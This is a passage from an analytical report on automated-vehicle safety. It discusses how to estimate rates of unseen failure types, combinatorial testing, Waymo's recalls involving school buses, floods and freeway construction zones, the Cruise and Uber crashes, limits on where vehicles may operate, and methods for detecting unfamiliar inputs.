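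$$\frac{E[f_1]}{T}=\sum_i r_i\,e^{-r_iT}=R(T)$$

This is the same as the remaining failure rate from the start of the section. Suppose both example systems drive ten million miles without any fixes. Each would record about 10,000 failures, so a simple count could not distinguish them. But in the thousand-type system, nearly every type would occur several times, and probably at most one would occur only once. In the million-type system, about 9,900 types would occur once and only about 50 twice. Dividing 9,900 by ten million miles gives one failure of an unseen type per 1,010 miles, which is correct.

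In a smaller example that a developer might face, a fleet drives two million miles on one software release and records 400 hazardous perception failures. Reviewers sort them into 120 types, of which 30 occurred once and 20 twice. The estimated rate of failures from unseen types is 30 divided by two million miles, or 15 per million miles, with a standard error of about 4. If engineers fixed all 120 types perfectly, failures would fall from one per 5,000 miles to about one per 67,000 miles, all from types not on the list.

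The estimate assumes that rates stay the same, that encounters are independent, and that somebody notices each failure. It would be distorted by a week of heavy snow that produces 40 related failures, because those encounters aren't independent. It also doesn't measure severity, since a rare type of failure that kills someone counts the same as one that makes the vehicle hesitate. A count of zero doesn't prove safety. If no type has occurred exactly once in two million miles, there could still be up to three unseen failures in that distance, at 95 percent confidence.

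Fixing failures promptly also distorts the count, because a fixed type cannot occur a second time. The thousand-type system would then show 1,000 types seen once and appear to have a large unseen remainder when it has almost none. To avoid this, analysts can count failures in a frozen release, or keep recording how often each triggering condition recurs after the fix. *Moving to the 12th cycle in fault prediction modeling* (2018), a post on the software researcher Derek Jones's blog, similarly objects that most software fault models use only the dates on which each fault first appeared, although a sound model also needs the number of faults that have appeared twice.

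The estimate depends even more on how finely reviewers divide failures into types. If they treat every failure as unique, all 400 failures in the example count as types seen once, and the estimate implies that fixing them would achieve nothing. Putting them all under "missed object" gives one type seen 400 times, which implies that nothing is left to find. A useful division groups failures that a single fix would eliminate, but nobody can be sure which failures belong together before making the fix.

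Developers of automated vehicles have statistical tools with similar aims. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat the search for scenario types as a coupon collector's problem, like completing an album of football stickers. They suppose that one type with a given probability remains undiscovered, and simulate how many scenarios a team must record to have probably seen every type. For a missing type that makes up one scenario in 1,000, about 3,000 recorded scenarios gave 95 percent confidence in three of the four distributions of scenario types they used. The fourth needed 46,000 because it already contained much rarer types. For a missing type ten times rarer, the first three needed about 30,000. A team can stop collecting scenarios once it has passed the required number without finding a new type.

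Three of those four distributions were fictional. The fourth comes from US government driving data that researchers had sorted by hand into six types, which, as Hauer and colleagues acknowledge, prevents the discovery of new ones. The choice of types can therefore decide in advance whether a catalogue counts as complete. A catalogue that includes "lane change" may be complete even if nobody has ever tested a lane change into low sun. The method addresses only whether the catalogue includes every type, not whether testers have examined each type thoroughly enough.

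Reliability engineers also have models that estimate how much of a product's initial failure rate comes from kinds of failure that testing has already revealed. A handbook from CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, includes one with options for delayed fixes and recurring failures. JHP, a German reliability consultancy, reports in its *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025) that it successfully applied a reliability engineering approach to the risk from undiscovered scenarios within an ODD. Its list of methods includes the Crow-AMSAA model, in which the total number of failures grows as a power of test time. If the exponent is well below one, new failures are becoming rarer as testing continues.

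### Rare faults in IBM's software

Engineers had measured a long tail of rare failures in conventional software decades before driverless cars reached public roads. In 1984, Edward Adams published an analysis of design errors that IBM customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation. That is 5,000 years on a single machine, so a developer testing on a few machines would have had almost no chance of finding them. But across 5,000 customers' machines, each fault would appear up to once a year.

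Ladkin infers that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two thirds of failures. That does not follow, because a third of the faults need not cause a third of the failures. Suppose a program has 33 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years and two that each cause one every ten years. The two common faults cause 0.2 failures a year, while all 33 rare ones together cause fewer than 0.007, about 3 percent of the total. This fits Adams's finding, as reported in *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999), that a small proportion of the hidden faults caused most failures in operation. Adams's tail was long, with many rare faults, but those faults added little to the overall failure rate. The heavy tail ceiling applies only if the many rare faults together cause a large share of failures.

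Other software evidence is mixed. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that each fault's failure rate is a fixed fraction of the one before it, and cites a NASA study that documented this pattern. If each rate is half the previous one, the combined rate of all faults rarer than a given fault is no more than the rate of that fault alone, so the rarest faults contribute little to the total failure rate.

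Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) describes a military-style command and control system that improved more slowly. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Both would have grown by the same factor if every tenfold range of failure rates had contained the same number of faults. Over that period, the system behaved more like one with a heavy tail of rare faults.

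How far these findings apply to roads is uncertain. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, describes Adams's dataset as tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had this information because it charged by machine usage. The IBM data also cover only mistakes in code that people wrote. An ADS has such mistakes too, but it can also fail when it meets something on the street that its training data did not prepare it for. The number of such situations does not depend on how carefully people wrote the program.

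### Combinations of ordinary things

The main reason to suspect a heavy tail on roads is that ordinary things can combine in so many ways. Suppose engineers describe a street scene with 20 attributes, such as the sun's height, road wetness, pedestrian clothing and traffic density, and allow five values for each. That gives 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, situations. At one test per second, a computer would need about three million years to try them all.

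Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed. In pairwise testing, engineers choose tests so that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. The 20 attributes form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 4,750 combinations. Each test covers 190 of them, and 50 well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all. If the system always misses yellow clothing under a low sun, at least one of those tests will expose the problem.

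Pairwise testing gives no such assurance about failures that need three conditions. If the system fails only with yellow clothing, a low sun and a wet road, a set of 50 tests has only about one chance in three of including that combination. For a particular combination of four values, the chance is about 8 percent. Engineers can cover all combinations of three or four, but the requirements grow quickly:

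| Coverage | Combinations of values to include | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,750 | 25 |
| Every three | 142,500 | 125 |
| Every four | 3,028,125 | 625 |

The minimum number of tests is the number of value combinations for any one group of attributes, and actual test sets are usually larger. Even 625 simulated tests would not be many for a developer, so choosing the right attributes and values is harder than running enough tests. A test set that omits clothing colour cannot show whether yellow raincoats cause failures, however many combinations it covers. A failure may also occur between two tested values, such as at a sun height of 5 degrees when the tests use 0 and 10. Learned perception can succeed on one image and fail on the next, almost identical one, so a single pass for each combination is weak evidence.

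Some combinations, like the construction worker holding a stop sign, change what the vehicle should do even when it detects everything correctly. Koopman also describes a student waiting at the corner in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. His list of complications in Pittsburgh includes families walking to worship on Friday evenings, Halloween, and students running across a busy road from the bus just before classes start. An engineer could add an attribute for each of these situations, but would have to think of the situation first.

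Those 95 trillion situations may involve far fewer types of failure. Most of the situations will never occur, and the system will handle many of the others correctly. One type of failure can also affect trillions of situations. If the system misses yellow clothing under a low sun whatever the other 18 attributes are, it will fail in 3.8 trillion situations, and one successful fix would deal with them all. The number of situations is therefore enough to rule out exhaustive testing, but not to determine whether the tail of failures is heavy.

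### How heavy is the tail on real roads?

Defenders of the list can accept this arithmetic and reply that a developer needs to catch only enough of the tail to make the system acceptably safe. Koopman agrees that this is the relevant standard, but he thinks reaching it is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Many failures harm nobody, so a system can have a long tail and still be acceptably safe. Suppose the target is no more than one serious crash per 100 million miles. After ten million miles of testing, the million-type system still fails once per 1,010 miles. If one failure in 10,000 leads to a serious crash, the vehicle has one about every ten million miles, which is ten times the target rate. If only one failure in 200,000 does, the vehicle meets the target even though 99 percent of its tail is still uncaught.

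The reply is sound, but it requires the developer to show how often an unlisted failure leads to a serious crash, and the list contains no such failures to examine. Crashes caused by known failures may be a poor guide to that rate if rare situations are more dangerous than common ones. Driving more slowly or adding an independent emergency brake could reduce the harm from failures that nobody has identified, but much of the safety would then come from those measures rather than from the list.

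Another reply is that failures have few physical causes, however many situations there are. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework is based on this reasoning. If nearly every failure has one of a few hundred such causes, the vehicle resembles the thousand-type system, and a well-organised list could cover most of the risk.

This reply is persuasive for sensor problems, but it leaves out learned models that misread a clear image, as with the yellow raincoats. Koopman also showed perception failures that depended on a person's surroundings, such as a system missing somebody who stood next to a light pole. Developers can still test the reply against their own records. If the causes are few, new failures should mostly repeat causes already on the list, and the number of causes seen only once should shrink as the miles accumulate.

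The most important reply is that retraining a model could correct many types of failure at once, including some that no vehicle has yet encountered. A conventional programmer corrects one fault at a time, but a model trained on more pictures of people in raincoats may also get better at recognising people in ponchos, costumes and high-visibility jackets. If each fix in the million-type system corrects a group of 100 types, the same ten million miles of testing remove 63 percent of the failure rate instead of 1 percent. If each fix corrects 1,000 types, the system becomes equivalent to the thousand-type system, and testing removes almost all of the failure rate. Much of the disagreement about the heavy tail is therefore about how far a fix generalises.

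There is evidence that training improves perception broadly. JHP compared three versions of a lidar perception algorithm, trained on increasingly large datasets. Between the second and third versions, the share of real objects that the algorithm detected rose substantially, without anyone listing the objects it had missed, while the share of its detections that were real objects barely improved. But these are averages, and a model can improve on average while still failing in rare situations.

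Other evidence suggests that some fixes generalise poorly. Koopman showed examples in which tiny changes to an image, designed to deceive a neural network, made it stop recognising a bus or a car. Such attacks are not typical of driving, but they show that success on one image does not guarantee success on others that look the same to a person. Ordinary haze and blur also caused significant problems. Retraining can fail to fix the problem it targets, as Waymo's experience with school buses suggests, and it may create new failures. Bishop and Bloomfield expect faults introduced by repairs to make little difference in the long run, because further use exposes them too. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad repair to a safety-critical system could do unlimited damage before that happens.

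Recent measurements of driving do show heavy tails, though in a different quantity. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyzed large collections of vehicle trajectories from several countries. They found that a shifted power law describes random variation in driving much better than a bell curve does, with nearly identical tails for human drivers and automated vehicles. Extreme deviations are far more common under a power law than under a bell curve, which helps explain why simulators based on bell curves often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates.

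This result describes the size of deviations, not the number of distinct types of failure. A car ahead that brakes exceptionally hard is an extreme case of a familiar event, and a longer following distance protects against a range of such cases. The power law is a good reason to distrust simulations that make extreme behaviour too rare, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether its system is closer to the thousand-type or the million-type example.

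Companies probably already have the data that could help answer that question. Hauer and colleagues note that manufacturers and suppliers usually have databases of recorded driving and know how often different scenarios occur in them. A developer could group each release's failures by the fix that resolved them, then publish the miles driven and the number of groups seen once, twice and more often. Outsiders could use those figures to estimate the unseen failure rate and check whether it was falling from one release to the next.

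## What recalls and crashes show about fixing failures one at a time

Developers rarely publish figures of that kind, but in the United States they must report safety defects to NHTSA, and each report begins a recall. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and updates their software itself, so a recall doesn't send them back to a dealer. In five of its eight recalls since the start of 2024, every affected car already had the fix when Waymo filed the report.

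The reports provide evidence for testing the enumeration argument's premises about finding and fixing failures. The table below draws on Waymo's filings and, for the two recalls of November 2026, on The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* and Rivers's (2026) *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | Reported events | Role of perception | After the fix |
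|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2024 | Pickup truck on tow at an angle | 444 | 2 collisions | None stated; wrong prediction of motion | No further recall |
| 10 June 2024 | Utility pole within the roadway | 672 | 1 collision | Partial; the map also had a gap | No further recall |
| 12 May 2025 | Chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Detection or response at fault | No further recall |
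| 10 December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | None stated; wrong priority | Violations continued |
| 6 May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 | 1 car entered floodwater | None; the car detected the water | Restrictions only, at the time of filing |
| 17 June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Failure to recognise the zone, wrong priorities, or both | Similar incidents from October |
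| 19 November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents | Not stated | No fix yet; freeway driving suspended |
| 19 November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | 1 collision | The car lost sight of the officer | Too early to judge |

### Foreseeable situations, unforeseen details

A driving instructor could have listed most of these situations. Tech Brew observes that many robotaxi incidents, including those with school buses, involve situations too common for people to call edge cases. Waymo had found at least one of the problems itself. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company had already identified chains and gates as an area for improvement and was working on updates when the regulator began asking about them in May 2024.

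In the same month, a Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a crash. The pole had to stand within the road's boundaries, with no hard edge around it on the map. The perception system had to give it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of the harm from hitting it. The pole had to be in the car's intended path. Finally, there had to be nothing else nearby that would make the car steer clear. A developer could have listed "utility pole" as an edge case and tested it many times without ever combining all four conditions.

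The collisions with a towed pickup truck are the most plausible example of a rare event. In December 2023, also in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo (2024) explains that its software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the two vehicles' directions did not match. One Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo judged such encounters to be exceptionally rare, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

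Cars running the same software share the same weaknesses, so one rare situation can cause several failures before engineers can react. In 2026, for example, five Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May.

Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, compared collecting edge cases to a game of Pokémon and told Tech Brew that it doesn't work because vehicles keep meeting new situations. Waymo's recalls only partly support this, because its cars mostly had trouble with situations that its engineers must have known about. This suggests that a list can fail because it covers situations in too little depth, as well as because it omits some.

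### Wrong priorities

NHTSA's form has a separate field for the cause of a defect, but none of the six filings from February 2024 to June 2026 has a substantive entry there. The causes in the table come from Waymo's short descriptions of the defects, and Waymo doesn't attribute any of the recalls to perception alone in those descriptions.

The flood is the clearest case of a failure that a list of perception failures would miss, because the car perceived the hazard correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt.

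The collision behind the hand-signal recall is harder to classify. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer waved a Waymo car to a stop at an intersection on 8 May 2026, and the car obeyed. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. Better detection alone would not have helped, because sensors can't see through passing vehicles and the car needed to keep following the instruction while the officer was hidden.

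In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. In the Bay Area incidents, the cars drove between the cones that marked the closed lane. If a car detects the cones but treats something else as the greater danger, it may have perceived the road correctly.

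A broader list could include conflicts between priorities, since analysts can apply guidewords to planning as well as to perception. But the number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of rules. Thirty driving rules form 435 pairs, and two rules may conflict only in certain traffic conditions.

### The school-bus case

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo had designed its cars to do this and also to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", a group that included school buses.

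The two rules came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the way.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known incident, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this incident through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of another incident, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers identified the conflict in October, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It linked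 12 citations and no collisions to the behaviour, and filed the recall in December.

This is unusually direct evidence that fixes and other changes can create new failures. The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. A change to prediction, intended as an improvement, made the rule dangerous. A list of failures from the previous release could not have included this one, though thorough tests with stopped buses might have caught it before deployment.

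The update did not end the violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 in total and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses, but this didn't work, according to the headline of a March 2026 *Wired* article that Koopman cites.

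Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning is responsible. He argues that it can be hard to work out which training data will change a bad behaviour that a model has learned. He presents this as speculation. It does not fit the original defect well, because Waymo traced that defect to a conflict with a deliberate design feature, but it could explain some of the later violations.

Another possible explanation is that a car can pass a school bus for several unrelated reasons. In March 2026, the NTSB announced that it was investigating a January incident (Geo News, 2026). Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a news aggregator's article, describes a January incident in which a car stopped for the bus but drove on after a remote human agent gave it wrong information. If that account is accurate, the November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented the violation.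 Removing one cause is therefore not enough for a developer to mark "passes a stopped school bus" as solved.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had been adequate. The regulator noted that "a majority of incidents" happened after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can break the rule without being cited.

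### The return of the construction-zone problem

Waymo's June 2026 software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

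Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. One Waymo car also tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide.

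It is not clear whether the same defect came back. Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances", while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the earlier issue as similar. The difference matters to the case for listing failures because a failed repair and a second, unlisted cause would call for different remedies. Under the June repair, the car slows down only if it detects a possible construction zone, so that measure gives no protection when the car misses the zone completely.

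The incident counts don't show how well the repair worked either. Waymo's filing for the first recall lists 13 incidents over 38 days, with some freeway restrictions in place. The second recall covers 11 incidents over 40 days in the autumn. The repair removed most of the risk if the fleet drove three times as many freeway miles in the second period, but very little of it if the mileage was the same.

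On the day of the flood incident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, which in effect narrowed the ODD. In May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy for the recall was still in development. Restricting where and when cars drive can reduce risk before engineers know how to correct the behaviour, but it depends on predicting where the floods will be.

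### Tempe and San Francisco

The fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe comes closest to the failures a perception list is supposed to prevent, because the system kept reclassifying the woman it hit. But the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It added that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to trust the automation too much. Correcting the classification would not have fixed any of these problems.

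The other crash involved a driverless car from Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her too and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent, hired by Cruise's lawyers to conduct a technical investigation, found that the system had misidentified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to move out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera, and the system detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a collision of this type.

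Perception failed here, but the severity of the outcome also depended on a response the designers had intended to be safe. Pulling over, which is sensible after a minor scrape, is dangerous when a person is under the car. To list this failure in advance, analysts would have had to consider what the car might misperceive after a crash as well as before it.

Both cases also show that a company that learns from crashes fixes a problem only after it has caused harm. The towed-truck collisions that led Waymo to correct its software caused only minor vehicle damage, but Uber changed the rules that contributed to the Tempe crash only after a woman had died. Fixing failures as they appear is much easier to defend when the first occurrence is likely to be mild, and Koopman argues that aviation would never have become so safe by waiting for planes to crash.

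### Crashes in ordinary conditions

In one study, more than 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* and conclude that testing should cover basic driving ability as well as extreme cases.

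That conclusion is reasonable, but the percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because most driving also takes place in ordinary conditions. Suppose 95 percent of miles are driven in ordinary conditions and 90 percent of crashes happen there. The other 5 percent of miles then account for 10 percent of crashes, so unusual conditions are about twice as dangerous per mile. The share of crashes alone does not show how well a vehicle handles unusual conditions.

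The result also depends on what counts as unusual. A stopped school bus on a dry road at noon is an ordinary scene to a person, but Waymo's software did not handle it properly. A study that sorts crashes by road conditions and prior behaviour would miss edge cases like this. If the study includes crashes in which another driver hits the automated vehicle, some of the 90 percent may not involve a system failure.

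### Recalls as a sign that the process works

A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology as it moves into more complex environments. A company that has never issued a recall might have safer cars, or it might not be looking for defects.

The filings give some support to this view. Waymo began deploying its fix for towed vehicles nine days after the two collisions. It found the first school-bus incident itself and had an update on the road about six weeks later. Once a fix exists, every car can receive it, whereas teaching one human driver to stop for school buses doesn't teach the others. The fix for chains and gates took much longer. The earliest collision NHTSA cited was in December 2022, and Waymo released the software it later offered as the remedy in November 2024.

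The fleet has also grown. The first recall in the table covered 444 vehicles and the latest two covered 4,488, so Waymo would now see about ten times as many incidents even if the failure rate and the distance each car drives had stayed the same. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a statement in which Waymo defended its record during the school-bus recall by citing far fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers have. Such a comparison can be correct even when a particular repair fails, because the crash rate does not include school-bus violations without a collision.

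To judge a repair, outsiders need to know how many times the failure could have recurred. For school buses, they need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update, and how many they passed illegally. For closed lanes, they need the number of closures the cars encountered, or at least the freeway miles driven. None of Waymo's six filings from February 2024 to June 2026 includes these figures.

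## Operating limits, detection of unfamiliar situations and remote help

Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in floods and on freeways before its engineers had a lasting fix for either problem. Developers usually plan such restrictions from the start by declaring the conditions in which the system may drive, and the vehicle checks those conditions during each trip. Developers also try to make the vehicle detect situations they did not anticipate when they set those limits, and then stop or ask a person for help. These measures could make a failure harmless even if nobody had listed it in advance, but most of them work only if the vehicle detects that something is wrong.

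### Declaring the limits

In the SAE J3016 standard, the source of much of the industry's vocabulary, the conditions that make up an operational design domain (ODD) can include geography, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO 34503 sorts these conditions into scenery (such as roads, junctions and temporary structures), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own motion). A short specification for an imaginary robotaxi might look like this.

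| Group | Condition | Allowed | Excluded | How the vehicle checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads | Mapped city streets with limits up to 45 mph | Freeways, unpaved roads | Map and position |
| Scenery | Roadworks | Closures that leave one marked lane open | Full closures | Cameras, lidar, notices of planned closures |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 7 mm per hour | Heavier rain | Rain sensor, weather service |
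| Environment | Standing water | None across the lane | Water of unknown depth | Cameras, lidar |
| Environment | Mobile connection | Delay under half a second | Longer delay or no connection | Continuous measurement |
| Dynamic | Traffic control | Lights and signs | Police directing traffic by hand | Cameras |

A vehicle can check its position against a map almost perfectly. Detecting standing water or a police officer's gestures is much harder, because it depends on the same perception system whose weaknesses the operating limits are supposed to allow for.

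An ODD also doesn't specify what the vehicle must do inside it. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, describe this gap using a six-layer model from the German PEGASUS project, which covers road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. For example, the roadworks row above allows the robotaxi to enter a narrowed road, but engineers still have to specify how slowly it should go and how much room it should leave for workers.

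In California, the ODD is also a legal boundary. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) says that a manufacturer must identify its ODD when it applies to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a deployment permit, and must get the DMV's approval before expanding the area. In December 2022, Waymo's ODD included San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula in January 2024, then San José and other parts of the peninsula in March 2025. In November 2025, it approved more areas in northern and southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Evidence from the old streets and the old vehicle may not apply to the new ones, so part of the safety case needs to be reviewed again with each expansion.

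### What a restriction can achieve

Excluding a condition prevents every failure that depends on it, whether or not anybody has found that failure. In the earlier example, ten million miles of testing uncovered about 9,950 of a million failure types. If 300,000 of those types can occur only on freeways, keeping the vehicle off freeways prevents all of them, including about 297,000 that testing had missed. This is the best argument for a narrow ODD, since a list of failures cannot prevent the ones nobody has found.

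The remaining roads are no safer than before, though. If passengers take the same trips on city streets, the vehicle spends more time among pedestrians and junctions and meets many of the other 700,000 types more often. A narrower ODD also does not make exhaustive testing possible. In the earlier example with 20 attributes of five values, excluding two of the values for ten of the attributes still leaves about 577 billion of the 95 trillion possible situations.

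### Limits that are hard to observe

Sometimes a vehicle can detect that it has left its ODD only after the fact. Clear ice can look like wet asphalt to a camera, and the car can detect the difference from wheel slip only once it is on the ice. It may then be able to brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, and at that rate it needs about 390 metres to stop from 100 km/h. Temperature readings and weather reports give some warning but may miss an individual frozen bridge. Koopman notes that spilled oil or sand can make even dry pavement slippery.

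Conditions also change during a trip. If heavy rain starts ten minutes into a half-hour ride, refusing new passengers doesn't help the car already on the road. Developers therefore need to make the conditions for starting a trip stricter than the vehicle's actual driving limits, so that it has time to finish the trip or find somewhere to stop. Officials can also change where vehicles may drive. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary restricted zone. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it.

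An ODD gives the least protection in situations where each individual condition is allowed. Koopman's example is a damp road after the rain has stopped. A system trained only on dry and wet days may treat the road as entirely dry or entirely wet, and an ODD that permits dry and wet roads would also permit a damp one. Likewise, if a developer allows the vehicle to cross an intersection where the traffic lights have failed, a power cut that disables the lights at hundreds of intersections at once would not breach the ODD at any of them.

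### The freeway restriction of 2026

Waymo's freeway service is an example of a company and a regulator narrowing an ODD after failures. Waymo introduced freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025 and in Miami the following May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Later that May, it paused them in all four areas while it worked on how its cars handled construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of the service on 29 July, a month after the new software had reached every driverless car. Austin followed in September.

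After further incidents in early November, the DMV imposed its freeway ban on the 11th. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The DMV said that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction, and after Waymo had made corrections in response to similar incidents in May. A limit on driving in construction zones works only if the car recognises each zone, whereas the car needs only a map to obey a ban on freeways. In effect, the DMV replaced a condition that Waymo's cars had repeatedly failed to observe with one that they can check almost perfectly. The ban has a large drawback, because it excludes every freeway mile to avoid a small number of closures.

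The ban does not apply to city streets, which also have construction zones, police and emergency vehicles. Lower speeds give the car and the workers more time to react, so the restriction can still reduce the danger, but it does not fix the underlying weakness. Before it considers lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles "and other roadway situations", in CBS News's wording. The last category is open-ended, so testing only the kinds of closure that have already caused trouble would not be enough.

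### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Developers cannot list every condition in a vehicle's operating limits, so they also want the vehicle to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its model's training data. A detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. SMIRK, the simulated braking system described earlier, includes such a check on its camera images.

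The simplest score comes from the classifier itself. For each class *k*, the network produces a number *z<sub>k</sub>*, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The unfamiliarity score is one minus the largest probability. Suppose a network has only three classes (road sign, pedestrian and vehicle), and a person in a yellow raincoat produces the values 8, 2 and 1 for them, in that order. The probability of "road sign" is then 99.7 percent, and the score is only 0.003. Because the probabilities add up to one across the known classes, they show which class fits best, but not whether any class fits well. Koopman describes a similar error, in which a system classifies anything yellow as a road sign.

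Another approach is to measure how far the input lies from the training data. Inside the network, each input *x* becomes a list of numbers *f(x)*, called features. Engineers record where the training examples cluster among the possible feature values. For a cluster with mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

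With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the feature is road grip and the training data contain equal numbers of dry roads, averaging 0.8, and wet roads, averaging 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. A damp road at 0.65 is three standard deviations from either cluster, and an icy road at 0.1 is eight from the nearer one, so a suitable threshold would flag both. But if an engineer fits one broad cluster to all the data, its centre is at 0.65. The damp road then has a distance of zero and is rated as the most normal, even though it never appeared in training.

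Developers can also train several networks separately, for instance from different random starting values, and compare their outputs. The networks in such an ensemble tend to agree where training data are plentiful and disagree where they are sparse. If five networks estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian as 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. If all five gave 0.5, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero, which would suggest a familiar but ambiguous object, such as a distant shape in the dark. An ensemble of five needs about five times as much computation as one network, and networks with the same gap in their training data can make the same mistake, so all five might classify the raincoat as a road sign.

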